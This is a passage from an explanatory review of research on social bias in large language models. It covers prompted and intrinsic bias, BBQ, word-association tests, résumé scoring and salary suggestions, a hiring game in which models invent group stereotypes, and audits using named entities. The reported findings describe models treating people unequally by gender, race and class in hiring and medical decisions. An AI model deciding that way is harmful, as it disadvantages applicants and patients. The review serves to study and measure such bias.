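The most effective of the published methods first replaces potentially biasing terms with neutral placeholders, then asks the question with the original words. It reduced Llama 3 8B's average bias to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69. In the other three models the correlation remained at least 0.88, which the team counted as a failure to stop bias transfer. But the average bias fell in those models too, for example from 28.2 to 18.0 points in Falcon. Someone affected by the model's answers would care more about that drop than about the correlation.

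Bias can even rise as the correlation falls. The team also began each prompt by stating a reversed stereotype, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This lowered the correlation to −0.80 in Llama 3 70B. The average bias rose from 9.9 to 29.0 points because the model now favoured the reversed stereotype.

### Question answering, and models before instruction tuning

The Apple team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In one example, two friends are at a party, one well dressed and the other casually dressed. The model is told which of them played loud music all night and asked who was a rude guest. A group's bias score is the share of negative questions among those the model answered by choosing that group, and a score of 0.5 is neutral.

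| Type of group | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Age has only two classes, old and not old, and any two points lie on a straight line. The correlation for age is therefore close to 1 whenever the same class scores higher in both tests and the scores vary little between seeds. The team also reported only the types of group with statistically significant results, so the overall results may be less consistent than they look. The moderate correlations for nationality and sexual orientation suggest that the near-constancy found for gender and jobs does not hold generally.

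All these models had gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. To test the effect of this training, the team also examined the base versions of Mistral and Falcon, which had not yet gone through it. Plain-text and prompted scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 in these base models too. The plain-text scores before and after instruction tuning correlated at 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon, so the training hardly changed the pattern of stereotypes. It weakened them slightly, with average bias falling from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon.

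Other tests suggest that such training can increase bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that alignment, the training meant to make a model's answers acceptable, increased racial bias in word association tasks. They attribute this to a reduced awareness of race. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different biases and different tests. Neither is evidence that training a model to give acceptable answers removes its stereotypes.

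### Changing the associations and testing the decisions

The Apple team makes no claim about cause, but it did try a first intervention in Mistral. A Transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights for the other words in the text. When the team replaced the output of the ten most biased heads with its average value, Mistral's plain-text bias fell from 34.1 to 27.0 points. The team did not report the prompted test for the altered model, which would have shown whether the answers also changed.

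Arzaghi and colleagues carried an intervention through to decisions. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 to hold more balanced associations between gender and money or work, and then checked whether classifiers built on these models became fairer. The training uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If the model gives the stereotypical answer a probability $p_s$ and the other answer $p_a$, the bias is

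$$\text{gap} = \frac{|p_s - p_a|}{p_s + p_a}$$

With probabilities of 0.30 for "women" and 0.10 for "men", the gap is 0.5. The training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L = -\lambda_1 L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{learn}} + \lambda_3\,(p_s - p_a)^2 + \lambda_4 L_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is $-\log p_s$ and $L_{\text{learn}}$ is $-\log p_a$, all averaged over the questions. The first term has a minus sign, so it lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, while the second raises the probability of the alternative. Together they could create the opposite stereotype, so the third term penalises any difference between the two probabilities. The last term penalises changes to the model's predictions on neutral text. The third term would not be enough alone, because if both probabilities fell to a tenth of their original values, the penalty would fall from 0.04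 to 0.0004 while the gap stayed at 0.5. The second term counters this by keeping $p_a$ up.

Arzaghi and colleagues studied decisions about credit, income and employment, using three standard data sets (German Credit, Adult and ACS Employment). They used the language models both to supply vectors to a separate classifier and, after fine-tuning, as classifiers themselves. They compared results for men and women by the rate of favourable predictions, true and false positive rates, and accuracy. They chose the final version of each classifier by accuracy alone, so that apparent fairness could not influence the choice.

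The training significantly reduced the models' gender bias. It also made decisions fairer in most combinations of model, data set and fairness measure, without a significant loss of accuracy. Combining the method with gender-swapped training data or prompts for self-correction improved the results further. Because there were exceptions, a developer can't assume that the method will help in a particular case.

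This is better evidence for a causal link than any correlation between two scores, because the researchers changed the associations themselves. The result differs from that of Steed and colleagues, who found in 2022 that altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning hardly changed its bias in predicting occupations. One plausible reason is that Arzaghi and colleagues changed associations about loans and work, then tested decisions on the same subjects, credit and employment. Katô and Miyao similarly moved the occupations that WinoBias uses. Arzaghi and colleagues' result doesn't show that removing a different gender stereotype, such as one about school subjects, would make lending fairer.

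### Word associations as predictors of GPT-4's decisions

Researchers can't run WEAT on a model whose vectors are secret. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore had models state their associations in words. A typical prompt lists words about weddings and offices in random order and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. Let $N(s, X)$ be the number of words from list $X$ that the model gives to name $s$. With Julia as $a$, Ben as $b$, and the wedding and office words as $X_a$ and $X_b$, the score is

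$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

The score runs from −1, a complete reversal of the stereotype, to 1. If the model gives Julia six of seven wedding words and two of seven office words, Ben gets one wedding word and five office words, and the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58.

In a second test, the model makes a decision about related content. For example, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found significant bias for 19 of the 21 with each test, although the bias was weaker in the decisions. GPT-4 showed bias even though it had correctly answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions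 by saying there was not enough information.

One test of whether associations predict decisions had GPT-4 do an association task and a decision task in a single prompt, so each association score could be paired with a decision. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 (the maximum) as at 0 (no bias). For example, if the probability were 50% at 0, it would be 73% at 1. Bias scores from embeddings also predicted the decisions, but less strongly.

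Two features of the design favour word associations over embeddings as predictors of GPT-4's decisions. First, GPT-4 made its decision just after writing down which words belonged to Julia and which to Ben, and a language model's earlier output influences what it writes next. Separate prompts might give a weaker relation. Second, the embeddings came from two other OpenAI models, because GPT-4's own are not public. If they differ too much from GPT-4's, they would predict its decisions poorly even if embedding scores work well in general. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, whose embeddings they could read, and word associations were again the better predictor. So the use of other models' embeddings doesn't fully explain the difference.

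The embedding scores and the word associations had a correlation of 0.36 across single prompts and 0.72 after averaging over the prompts for each stereotype. Some of that increase is expected because averaging reduces random error. In Llama 3, the two scores agreed only after averaging. An embedding score may therefore indicate which stereotypes are strong in a model without predicting how it will answer a particular prompt.

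Stated associations can also be unstable. According to the supplementary tables of Bai and colleagues, GPT-4's score for associating Hispanic names with negative words was 0.89 in a pilot study and almost zero in a larger replication a few months later. The score for Arab and Muslim names fell from 0.56 to −1, and rewording the prompt raised it to 0.21 or 0.12. The scores for the words "black" and "white" were close to the maximum every time. A single prompt wording is therefore enough to detect some associations but not others.

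The same pair of tests has since found bias in medical settings. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), 66.4% of the valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern, where 50% would be neutral. In one example, ChatGPT-4o had to choose whether John, a white patient, or Marcus, a Black patient, was likely to follow medical advice. It chose John, although the prompt contained no information about either patient's behavior.

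### Surnames and social class in Chile

In these decision tests, the model must treat two people differently and knows almost nothing about them except their group. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested what happens when the model has relevant evidence. The study used Chilean surnames, which carry information about social class because high-status families in Santiago have a distinct cluster of surnames and live in a few neighbourhoods.

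The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare names were a control, because elite surnames are also unusual and a model might respond to rarity alone. To measure association, each model distributed 100 points over the kinds of university, and the kinds of secondary school, that a person with a given surname might have attended. The score is the average number of points given to the high-status options.

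In the test of decisions, the models scored 192 invented profiles of applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four pieces of relevant evidence. The models scored it once with an elite surname, once with a common one and once with no name, and the evidence did not change.

A result that is not significantly different from zero may only mean that the measurement was too imprecise to detect an effect. Abdullah X therefore set a margin in advance, 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, and tested whether the data could rule out larger effects. Both columns of numbers in the table show the result for elite surnames minus the result for common ones.

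| Model | Association, points | Decision effect, standard deviations | Larger effects ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | no |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | no |
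| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | no |

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare ones. In five models, the effect on decisions was within the margin. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell whether the effect was within it. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a significant effect on decisions, which was small.

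Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, but this is weak evidence of a relationship because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Abdullah X calculated it from raw scores, although the models used very different scoring scales. The standardised effects in the table give a correlation of −0.19.

A finer analysis paired each elite surname with a common one in each model, which gave 80 data points and a correlation of 0.07. The points are not independent, since ten come from each model, and each decision effect would be based on only about 19 profiles if the pairs shared the profiles evenly. There was also little to predict, because differences between measured effects are mainly noise when most of the true effects are close to zero.

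The effect sizes are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points than common ones, yet the surname changed its average decision by only a hundredth of a score point. A strong association therefore does not always lead to unequal decisions. This does not show that the models are fair in general, because the profiles were artificial and an average near zero could hide opposite effects in different cases. Abdullah X had planned repeated runs and a test in English, but dropped them when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.

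The results probably differ from GPT-4's workshop decisions partly because the profiles contained relevant evidence, which the models used. Every model's scores correlated with the strength of the evidence, from 0.67 for Qwen to nearly 1 for Gemini. The format probably matters too, since the models scored one profile at a time. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes or no about one person at a time, its decisions were less biased than when it had to divide two options between two people. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities.

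The WinoBias results fit the same explanation. Llama 3 70B showed little bias when grammar settled the answer and much more when it had to infer the answer from the situation described. Stereotypes seem to influence a model most when the task gives it little else to use.

### Correlations within a model and across models

The correlations of 0.94 and above compare occupations within one model, while most of the weak correlations from 2021 and 2022 compare whole models. The two kinds can differ completely, even when every measurement is perfect. In the invented example below, each row gives one model's scores for a carpenter, a mechanic, a librarian and a nurse, in that order. Positive scores lean towards men.

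| Model | Intrinsic scores | Scores after prompting | Average intrinsic bias | Average prompted bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15, 5, −5, −15 | 30, 10, −10, −30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30, 10, −10, −30 | 15, 5, −5, −15 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 45, 15, −15, −45 | 15, 5, −5, −15 | 30 | 10 |
| D | 60, 20, −20, −60 | 30, 10, −10, −30 | 40 | 20 |

Within each model, the prompted scores are a fixed multiple of the intrinsic ones, so the correlation across occupations is exactly 1. Across the four models, the correlation between the last two columns is exactly 0. Prompting doubles the bias of model A, halves that of B and D, and reduces that of C to a third, and these multipliers are unrelated to the order of the occupations. Pooling all 16 pairs of scores does not solve the problem, because the resulting correlation of 0.87 mostly reflects the stereotype that the models share.

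A developer using model D can use its intrinsic scores to predict which occupations bias will affect. But average intrinsic bias would not help a developer choose between models, because model A, which has the lowest average, has the same prompted bias as the model with the highest.

The 0.94 should therefore be compared with another within-model correlation. Steed and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between RoBERTa's intrinsic bias and its bias after fine-tuning on biographies. So bias does transfer more strongly in prompted models than in fine-tuned ones, but the difference is smaller than the usual summary suggests, which is that bias transfers only in prompted models. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since predicting an occupation from a biography is much further from the intrinsic test than answering a question about the same sentence.

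Bias in associations can correlate strongly with bias in applications across models. In Katô and Miyao's experiment with static embeddings, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.91 once the word lists matched the application. No comparable experiment exists for prompted large language models, and the published averages are too few to replace one. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had the strongest bias in decisions and were among the strongest in associations, while Alpaca 7B and the smallest Llama 2 model had weak bias in both. But those last two models may have answered partly at random, which would lower both scores.

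The four models in *Bias after Prompting* are too few to support a firm conclusion about whether models with more plain-text bias also have more few-shot bias. The correlation between their average plain-text and few-shot biases is 0.85, but with four data points it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Without Llama 3 70B, the correlation is −0.26.

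## 2025 to 2026: forms of bias in large language models that static embeddings cannot show

A static embedding is a fixed table of numbers from which researchers can only read associations. A large language model can also refuse a request, write out steps before it answers, and change its choices in response to feedback. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found social bias in all of these behaviours, although some results showed no bias and others showed the opposite of the usual stereotype. Some of these findings could have been predicted from static embeddings, such as the occupations in which women are favoured, but the rest involve behaviour that static embeddings don't have.

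### Longer reasoning for pairings that go against a stereotype

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used the number of tokens in those steps as a substitute for reaction time in the Implicit Association Test. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time.

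Each prompt lists the words that stand for men, women, career and family, then gives a rule that pairs men with career and women with family, or the reverse. It ends with one name, such as "Steve", for the model to categorize. In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 tokens to sort "Steve" under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one. Lee and Lai ran this test on the ten associations that Caliskan and colleagues had used for WEAT, with 20 wordings of the question. They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

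| WEAT tests with the same associations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The other four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 10: flowers, instruments, age | more tokens for reversed pairings | more tokens for reversed pairings |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8: race, career, mathematics, science | more tokens for stereotypical pairings | more tokens for reversed pairings |
| 5: race, third version | more tokens for stereotypical pairings | more for reversed pairings in o3-mini and Qwen3, no significant difference in two |
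| 9: mental and physical disease | slightly more tokens for stereotypical pairings | more for reversed pairings in Qwen3, no significant difference in three |

On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens for the reversed pairings. Its nine significant effect sizes (the difference in tokens divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 0.53 to 1.26. DeepSeek-R1's eight significant effect sizes were smaller, ranging from 0.12 to 0.72.

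GloVe had shown all ten associations, so its results match 35 of the 40 results for these four models. The exceptions are the null results on disease and Claude's reversal. Static embeddings also have no equivalent of the extra tokens, because looking up a vector takes the same amount of computation for every word.

Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training probably caused the reversal. In its reasoning, Claude often discussed whether the task was about bias, and it mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials 1,672 times. But 1,231 of those mentions came with reversed pairings, and on the race tests Claude wrote less for those pairings. Recognising the test therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and Lee and Lai do not identify the mechanism.

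Nearly all the refusals came in the race tests. Claude refused 21% of all its tasks, and 84% of its refusals concerned stereotypical pairings. O3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals concerned reversed pairings, mostly those linking African American names with pleasant words and European American names with unpleasant ones. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because they run longer than ordinary answers. Including them raised o3-mini's three effect sizes for race from 0.64–0.72 to 0.78–0.82.

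These results do not show that the models make unfair decisions. The task has a correct answer under either rule, and Lee and Lai did not test whether a model with a larger gap in tokens treats people less equally. The same gap appears with flowers and insects, where it harms nobody.

### Stereotypes that a model has learned not to endorse

Developers train large language models to avoid prejudiced answers, but this can change which statements a model endorses without removing the underlying association. Lee and Lai describe a 2024 experiment by Yachao Zhao and coauthors, who had GPT-3.5 fill the gaps in analogies such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" and then judge its own answers. The model tended to write that women are nurses as men are surgeons, and then to label that statement wrong.

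There was an early sign of this in research on static embeddings. After Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from word2vec, Gonen and Goldberg could still sort most words by their original gender lean. In that case, though, the bias remained in the part of each vector that had not been removed. A static embedding contains associations but makes no judgements, so it can't show a conflict between the two.

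Models newer than GPT-3.5 show a similar split. Bai and colleagues found it in eight models that seemed unbiased on standard tests. In 2026, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reported stereotyped associations in all ten models tested. On a scale where zero means no bias, the average scores were highest for race (0.61) and socio-economic status (0.56). Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decisions.

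These scores don't show whether a model's associations are stronger than people's. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* introduced a measure that applies to both. The researchers give a person or a model a cue word and collect the words given in response. They link each cue to its responses in a network, then simulate priming, in which hearing one word makes related words easier to recall. Activation starts at one word and spreads along the links, and the amount that reaches a second word measures the association between them.

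In an invented example, "woman" passes 60% of its activation to "mother" and 40% to "work", while "man" passes 20% to "father" and 80% to "work". "Mother" and "father" each pass half of what they receive to "home", and "work" passes a tenth. "Home" then receives 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 from "woman" and 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 from "man", so its association with women is nearly twice as strong as its association with men.

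The study covered gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party in several widely used models. It found that the models' biases resembled people's in some respects and differed in others. A static embedding could have shown much of this, because a list of each word's nearest neighbours also forms a network. The new method's main advantage is that it needs only a model's answers, which matters because developers of the largest models usually keep the vectors secret. The paper also points out that the studies that found little connection between intrinsic and extrinsic bias took their intrinsic scores from inside the models. Their negative results therefore don't cover associations expressed in a model's answers.

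### Reasoning and answers with different bias

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check both the reasoning and the answer for bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on BBQ, which the Apple team had also used. BBQ has 58,492 questions on 11 types of social bias. Some questions give too little information to answer, so the right choice is to say so. In one example, two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the question is who did it.

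Rajwal and colleagues compared bias in the answers and reasoning of five small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5 7B. The developers of these models have since released newer ones. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to label each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and they labelled an answer as biased if it was wrong. The correlation between the two labels was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias, and ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and socio-economic status. They concluded that models with biased answers do not always have biased reasoning.

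The correlations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look. Both labels are yes-or-no, and two such labels can correlate perfectly only if they are equally common. If biased reasoning has a frequency of $p$ and biased answers a higher frequency of $q$, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

Suppose 10% of the reasoning and 30% of the answers are biased. Even if every piece of biased reasoning led to a biased answer, the correlation would be only 0.51. Errors in the labels would usually lower it further. When a model misreads a clear question and picks the wrong person, its answer counts as biased even if the mistake goes against the stereotype, and Llama 3 70B will have mislabeled some of the reasoning.

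An intervention in the same study gives better evidence that a model's written reasoning influences its answer. When Rajwal and colleagues put a model's own unbiased reasoning into the prompt, its answers generally became fairer, and biased reasoning made them less fair. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less. Even so, a developer can't assume that fair-looking reasoning will lead to a fair answer.

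Checking the reasoning automatically is also difficult. A program that searches for sensitive words would flag "The context does not state that a Hindu is the one selling drugs", which is exactly the right observation. Rajwal and colleagues compared six methods and scored them by F1 against the labels from Llama 3 70B. The best, with 0.84, was to ask another language model for its judgement. Their own method, called BRAIN, came close with 0.81. It works in three steps:

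1. Give the model the question and its context, and record the probabilities $p_1$ of the three possible answers.
2. Give it the question and only the written reasoning, and record the probabilities $p_2$.
3. Measure how far the two differ. If they are close, the reasoning agrees with the answer.

The reasoning counts as biased if it agrees with a biased answer or disagrees with an unbiased one. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

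$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1,p_2) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_1+p_2)$$

where KL is relative entropy, the quantity that Delobelle and colleagues used to compare templates. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1. If the context gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and the reasoning alone gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.32. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on a threshold that the researchers set on separate data.

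Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the five models fairer, as some did better on BBQ with it and others did worse. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found no significant reduction in implicit bias from such reasoning, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found a reduction only in some cases. Researchers could not have predicted these results from static embeddings, which produce neither reasoning nor answers.

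### Opposite gender gaps in different occupations

In November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of how six language models write and judge résumés. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. They were much newer than the models in most bias research, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more recent ones.

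The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, 60 per model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random and kept everything else the same. The models then scored each résumé and suggested a salary.

The bias began in the writing of the résumés, where those for women more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness to colleagues and a willingness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender and trained a classifier on what was left. It identified the intended gender 81% of the time, so plenty of information about gender remained, as it does in debiased word vectors.

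Across all occupations, the models' average scores for men and women were nearly equal. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of selection for the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's.

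Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains part of the disagreement, since a study's average depends on which jobs it includes. Averaging all of GPT-2's completions would also have hidden gender gaps that ran in opposite directions.

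A static embedding would have predicted the direction of these gaps quite well, because the gender associations of occupation words in GloVe closely followed the share of women in each job. But it could not have shown how many points an applicant loses, or that the bias enters at two stages. Changing only the stated gender on a résumé changed its score, and so did the wording that the models had chosen for each gender.

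The salary gap was small but widespread. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When a first name signalled gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

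Simple remedies mostly failed. Detailed facts about education and experience made the men's and women's résumés more alike, but the scoring was still biased. Asking the models for gender neutrality changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) stresses that the documents were experimental and that no real applicant gained or lost a job. The Chilean surname study found almost no effect of elite surnames on decisions, which suggests that such gaps don't extend to every group and task.

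Real hiring data show that averaging across jobs can hide disparities within individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a 2026 study of 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings, all screened by one company's software. The software used machine learning models, which were not necessarily language models. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which flags a position if the software recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most recommended group. They found no violation when they pooled all positions, but 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where the software failed the test for their group.

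Many gaps as large as the one in the résumé study would not break the rule. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, the ratio is 0.90, well above the limit. A gap of 4.8 points breaks the rule only when fewer than 24% of men pass.

Some models do not treat men and women equally even on average. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) found that the rate at which models recommended women for a callback ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Recommendations again varied by occupation, with men more likely to be recommended in construction and women in personal care. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and coauthors summarise a 2025 experiment in which leading models favoured women overall and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. WEAT results link men with careers, so they would have suggested a bias against women, the opposite of what the experiment found. They would also have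 suggested a penalty for African American names, but not that it falls on Black men in particular.

### New stereotypes from a few random successes

The biases described so far could all have come from training text. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports on a test of whether models also form stereotypes that no text contains. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that people had already played. The player assigns candidates to jobs and learns after each decision whether the hire succeeded. Each candidate belongs to one of four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all candidates are equally likely to succeed in any job.

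Human players formed stereotypes anyway. Those who hired a Tufa doctor and received negative feedback were unlikely to hire another, and players kept such beliefs after the game. When 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba played the game, they sorted the groups into different jobs much more strongly than people had. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced, did so most strongly. Within a family of models, the newer and larger ones with better reasoning were more biased.

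Good learning can produce this result without any prejudice at the start. Suppose every candidate succeeds nine times in ten, and a simple program estimates a group's success rate in a job from its $s$ successes and $f$ failures so far:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Every group's estimate starts at 1/2. The program hires from the group with the highest estimate, and switches only when another group's is higher. If the first Tufa doctor fails, the Tufa estimate drops to 1/3, and the program tries another group. If it then hires an Aima doctor who succeeds, the Aima estimate rises to 2/3. The program will now leave the Aima only if their failures as doctors outnumber their successes. The chance that this ever happens is $(0.1/0.9)^2$, or about 1.2%, so every later doctor will almost certainly be Aima, and the program will never try a Reku or Weki doctor. In a different job, chance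 may lead the program to hire only Weki.

This sorting doesn't reduce the number of successful hires, because the Aima doctors are as good as any others would have been, so feedback about success never corrects it. A weaker player that sometimes chose at random would keep trying other groups and discover that they do equally well. The researchers similarly explain the effect of capability by saying that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past outcomes and therefore explore less.

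The finding is a good reason to test hiring systems that learn from their own past decisions. It is weaker evidence about systems that score each résumé separately and never learn the outcome, and real applicants differ in skills and experience as well as in group. The trend with capability also suggests that current models might sort people more strongly than o3 did, but confirming this would require running the game on them.

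Static embeddings cannot express this form of bias. The vector for "Tufa" would mostly reflect geology, because tufa is also a kind of limestone, and fastText could build vectors for the other names from their character sequences. But these vectors would not indicate who makes a good doctor or change after a failed hire.

### The effects of model size and instruction tuning

The hiring game suggests that more capable models can be more biased, and so does a much larger test that uses real names instead of invented ones. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) inserts the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences that already determine the correct label. One sentence says that X announced an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. X is not credible in that sentence,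 whether X is Sweden or Algeria, so any change in the model's prediction must come from the name.

Each label has a weight, which is positive for desirable labels and negative for undesirable ones. The raw score $s(e,j)$ for a name $e$ in a sentence $j$ is the average weight under the model's probabilities. The researchers then compare it with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

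$$\delta(e,j) = \frac{s(e,j)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation over the names. The average of $\delta$ over about a thousand sentences per task is the bias score for that name. Suppose a model gives "not credible" (weight −1) a probability of 0.90 for Sweden and "credible" (weight 1) a probability of 0.10. The raw score is −0.80. If the average country scores −0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.04, Sweden's normalised score is 1.5. That looks large, but the model still gives Sweden the correct label.

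Elbouanani and colleagues ran twelve tasks in English, Russian and Chinese on sixteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families, producing 1.9 billion data points. The models included Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, which are no longer the newest in their families. The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, Western and wealthier countries over the Global South, and Western companies over others, and they penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. Prompting in Russian or Chinese did not remove the preference for the West.

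The sentences were synthetic, so Elbouanani and colleagues compared the results with those from real news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For Llama 3 70B, each name's bias in synthetic text correlated with its bias in real text at 0.88 to 0.98. These correlations are within a single model, so they confirm which names it favours but not which model is the most biased.

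Larger models showed more bias, and instruction tuning reduced it. The first finding should be read with caution because the normalised score is higher when a model's predictions are more consistent. A small model might have equally strong preferences but erratic predictions, so its scores for a country would vary from sentence to sentence and average closer to zero. If the comparison of model sizes uses these scores, part of the apparent increase in bias could be a decrease in noise. The same kind of measurement error weakens correlations between bias scores.

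A static embedding could have shown some of the underlying preferences, for example by placing the names of wealthy countries closer to pleasant words, but not that a name outweighs evidence in the sentence, because it does not combine the two into a prediction. It also has no stage that corresponds to instruction tuning.

The evidence on that last point conflicts. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied hiring decisions across 29 models and 177 occupations and found that alignment increased the influence of these characteristics. Both results can be correct because the tasks differ. In the audit, the sentence determines the correct label, so a model that follows instructions better should rely less on the name. A hiring decision often has no single right answer, and training a model to consider fairness could make its decisions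 depend more on race, gender or disability. Giving the same tuned and untuned models both kinds of task would test this explanation.
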